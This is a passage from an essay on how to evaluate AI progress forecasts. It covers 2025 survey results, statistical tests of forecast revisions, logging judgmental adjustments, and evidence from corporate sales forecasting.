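| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
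| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, with one overestimate and two clear underestimates. The forecasts about the wider world were worse. Respondents expected about half the revenue the companies achieved and more than three times the actual level of public concern. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, made similar mistakes. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

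The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified contained it, but only 58% of those for revenue did. An overlay that uses revenue therefore needs a wider error range than forecasters would intuitively give.

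Part of the revenue error arose because the $4.7 billion starting total used OpenAI's figure from August 2024. The correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct total gives $19.2 billion, which is far too low. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

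The FrontierMath question comes closest to a test of an overlay. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast went from about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement to about 10% above it afterward. It ended up closer to the result but moved about a third further than it should have. Some of the overshoot may have come from a change of measure, because OpenAI reported the 25% itself, while the final result used Epoch AI's evaluations, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%.

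These results cover one year, and the errors on different questions probably share causes. Most respondents followed AI Digest, and half of them expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The survey is decent evidence about how such people forecast benchmarks a year ahead, but it can't show how well overlays work in general. The 2026 survey should be more useful for the Automated Coder, because it includes coding uplift. Its designers found it helpful to register their 2025 predictions in advance, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

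### Predictable revisions

A forecaster can test her revisions without knowing any outcomes, because a sound forecast already includes any change she expects. The economist William Nordhaus turned this idea into a test, which in its simplest form fits

next revision = a + b × last revision + error.

For a sound forecast, a and b are both zero. If b is positive, the forecaster tends to keep revising her forecast in the same direction, which means she moved it too little at first, and if b is negative, she tends to reverse her revisions.

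In *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987), revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, which examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982, suggests that forecasters absorb news slowly and dislike large, sudden changes.

The size of b also shows how to correct the problem. If b is 0.5 and a forecaster moves a milestone six months earlier, she will on average move it another three months at the next update, then one and a half, and so on. These later moves add up to six months, so she should have moved it a full year at the start.

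Estimating b takes a lot of data. The standard error of b is about 1/√n for n revisions, so someone who revises every quarter needs 16 revisions, or four years, to detect a b of 0.5. Clements (1997) therefore pools revisions to forecasts of several events in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*. A Bank of England paper on UK inflation, *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, used seven events with about 23 monthly forecasts each. An AI group could pool its revisions for several milestones, but revisions made on the same day will share causes, so they will provide less evidence than the same number of independent revisions.

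### Revisions in the same direction

The test applies to the average revision, so a sound forecaster can still revise downward most of the time. Suppose a 70% forecast has a 90% chance of falling to 68% next quarter because there is no breakthrough, and a 10% chance of rising to 88% because there is one. The average is 0.9 × 68% + 0.1 × 88% = 70%, which matches the current forecast. Such a forecaster will often make several small downward revisions in a row.

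This matters for AI timelines, which mostly moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. The AI Futures Project's three updates in April, August and November 2026 all moved its timelines earlier. If each update were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. Some of the movement also came from changes to the group's model.

Agreement between forecasters is even weaker evidence of a mistake. Ten people who revised independently would all move in the same direction only once in 512 times. If their revisions are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7, they will do so about 35% of the time. Good forecasters should react similarly to the same report. Their shared reaction is suspicious only if an outsider could have predicted it from their previous revisions.

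Thezvi claims that many forecasters were late to update in November 2026, which would mean b is positive. The claim may be right, but there have been too few revisions so far to test it.

### Movement and uncertainty

A forecaster can also move back and forth without learning anything. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, give a test for this. For a series of probabilities p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, they define

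movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + …

and the uncertainty at any time as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

The proof takes one line of algebra. If a forecast goes from p to q, its movement minus its fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

For a sound forecaster, q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. A forecaster whose probabilities tend to drift back toward 50% will have too much movement.

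The engineers' survey illustrates the rule. It would move the forecast from 70% to either 77% or 64%, and the expected movement is 0.004. Uncertainty starts at 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and would average 0.206 afterward, which is also a change of 0.004.

Now suppose a forecast goes 0.70, 0.60, 0.72, 0.58, 0.70. The movement is

0.10² + 0.12² + 0.14² + 0.12² = 0.058,

but uncertainty is 0.21 at both the start and the end. The forecaster has changed her mind four times and is no more certain than before.

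This looks bad, but it may only mean that the news was contradictory. The equality holds on average, so any single series can depart from it. Under a general bound in the 2019 version by Augenblick and Rabin, we can reject sound updating at the 95% level for a forecast that starts at 70% only if movement exceeds about 2.5. For a pooled test, they recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 51 series like this one.

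They also applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. Movement was 20% higher than it should have been, and people who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair passed the test on average after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

Simulation noise can also produce excess movement. If a forecaster runs fresh draws for each update, with an effective sample size of 100, a 70% forecast has an error variance of 0.21/100 = 0.0021. Each update then adds about twice that, 0.0042, to the movement, which is as much as she would expect from the engineers' survey. She should therefore use several thousand draws before testing her revisions.

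Dates are harder to test than probabilities because they have no fixed scale. Whether a two-year revision is large depends on how uncertain the forecaster was about the date. If the forecast is a mean date, the expected total of the squared revisions equals the expected fall in variance. With a standard deviation of five years, the variance is 25, and a two-year revision accounts for 4 of that. AI forecasters usually publish medians without a variance, so the probability of arrival before a fixed date is a better forecast to test.

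Nordhaus found that forecasters moved too slowly, while the geopolitical forecasters moved too much. A finding from *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) could reconcile the two results. In an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones. Most signals about AI are weak, so frequent overlays will probably move the forecast too much, though a rare, decisive report may still move it too little.

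### The overlay log

To find out which overlays have these problems, a forecaster needs a record of each one. She should write the entry before she knows whether the overlay helped, and include:

- the signal, its vintage and the date she used it
- the forecast before and after, including the near-term predictions that changed
- the reason for the size of the change
- the date or event that will test it, and the date she removed it.

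An invented example shows why the total isn't enough. Suppose the base forecast predicted a coding uplift of 8 for the end of 2027, three overlays changed this to 7.2, and the true figure was 6.2. The overlays reduced the error from 1.8 to 1.0. To score each one, she removes it and recalculates the prediction:

| Overlay | Change in predicted uplift | Error without this overlay | Effect of the overlay |
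|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark result | −2.0 | 3.0 | Error fell by 2.0 |
| Staff survey | +1.0 | 0.0 | Error rose by 1.0 |
| News report | +0.2 | 0.8 | Error rose by 0.2 |

Only the benchmark overlay improved the forecast, and the other two adjustments made it worse. One case could be luck, but after a few dozen entries she can compare kinds of signal and see whether she usually adjusts too much. Foresight's *When and How Should Statistical Forecasts be Judgmentally Adjusted?* recommends keeping records for this purpose. The OTexts forecasting textbook adds, in *Judgmental adjustments*, that writing down a reason discourages needless changes.

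### Evidence from business forecasts

Companies have made adjustments like these to sales forecasts for decades. Software predicts next month's sales of each product, and staff change the prediction when they know something it leaves out, such as a planned promotion. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and found that adjustments improved average accuracy in three of them. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction.

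An earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), reports the average errors before and after adjustment as a percentage of actual sales, excluding the most extreme cases.

| Companies and direction | Median error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Three manufacturers, upward | 20.2% → 17.6% | 29.1% → 39.6% |
| Three manufacturers, downward | 20.7% → 15.7% | 46.9% → 26.6% |
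| Retailer, upward | 21.2% → 43.2% | 32.1% → 64.9% |
| Retailer, downward | 25.0% → 20.9% | 40.9% → 28.5% |

The manufacturers' upward adjustments improved median accuracy but made average accuracy much worse, because a few were badly wrong. More than a third went in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, calculate that all adjustments together cut the companies' average error by 3.6 percentage points, and that without the upward ones the cut would have been more than 20 points. They attribute the poor upward adjustments to optimism about sales.

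The retailer's results are partly due to its staff often using "forecast" to mean their estimate of how much stock would cover nearly any level of demand.

Shrinking every adjustment doesn't reliably reduce error. When Fildes and colleagues halved the adjustments in data they had set aside for testing, the average error of the manufacturers' upward adjustments fell from 42.5% to 38.1%. But for downward adjustments it rose from 29.8% to 49.3%, because those had already been too small. Banning the smallest half of adjustments didn't reliably help either. With good logs, the companies would have seen the difference between upward and downward adjustments, but their logs were poor. Three of the four systems had a place for notes, but staff couldn't use the notes to explain what they had done.

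A larger analysis is less favorable to adjustment overall. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments helped for only just over half of products. They saw little evidence that staff made good use of information the software lacked. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias improved them.

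The findings about small adjustments probably apply to AI forecasts, since people in both fields are tempted to react to noise. The findings about direction are less likely to apply, because sales staff have reasons to hope for high sales, while AI forecasters have no common reason to prefer early or late dates. The companies' software was also sometimes poor, and at the retailer, repeating the last sales figure beat both the software and the staff. The most important difference is that the companies were forecasting the next week or month and had thousands of outcomes to learn from.

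### From months to decades

The central objection to these tests is that a model can forecast well over months but badly over decades. Two models can predict the same coding uplift for 2027 while one puts the Automated Coder in 2029 and the other in 2045, and scoring their 2027 predictions won't show which is better. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted results on the AI research benchmarks about equally well (p = 0.39), so a year of results gave almost no evidence about which group was right.

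An overlay changes the forecast only through a bridge variable, and near-term scores show whether it improved the prediction of that variable. If the adjusted draws predict next year's uplift worse than the original draws did, there is little reason to prefer their forecast for 2035.

Passing the near-term test is weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives an overlay a 50% chance of improving the near-term prediction. She thinks it has a 70% chance of also improving the long-range forecast if it does, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Her overall probability that it improves the long-range forecast is therefore 40%. A decisive failure in the near-term test would lower that to 10%, and a decisive success would raise it to 70%. More near-term tests can't raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about the link between the bridge variable and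 the distant outcome.

She can reduce that doubt by scoring the same overlay after three months, six months, a year and two years. If the improvement shrinks quickly, as it did for GDP growth when Krueger and colleagues tilted their forecasts, she shouldn't expect it to last a decade. If it persists or grows, the case for the overlay is stronger. She can also test one link each time a milestone arrives. For instance, once an Automated Coder arrived, she could measure the time until TED-AI and compare it with the gap the model predicted.

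Tests of revisions apply to the long-range probability itself, so they don't depend on this link. But they detect only inconsistent updating. As Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge, someone who updates correctly given a mistaken view of how the signals arise can pass them. A forecaster could therefore pass every available test and still be wrong about 2035 because her model has the wrong equations.
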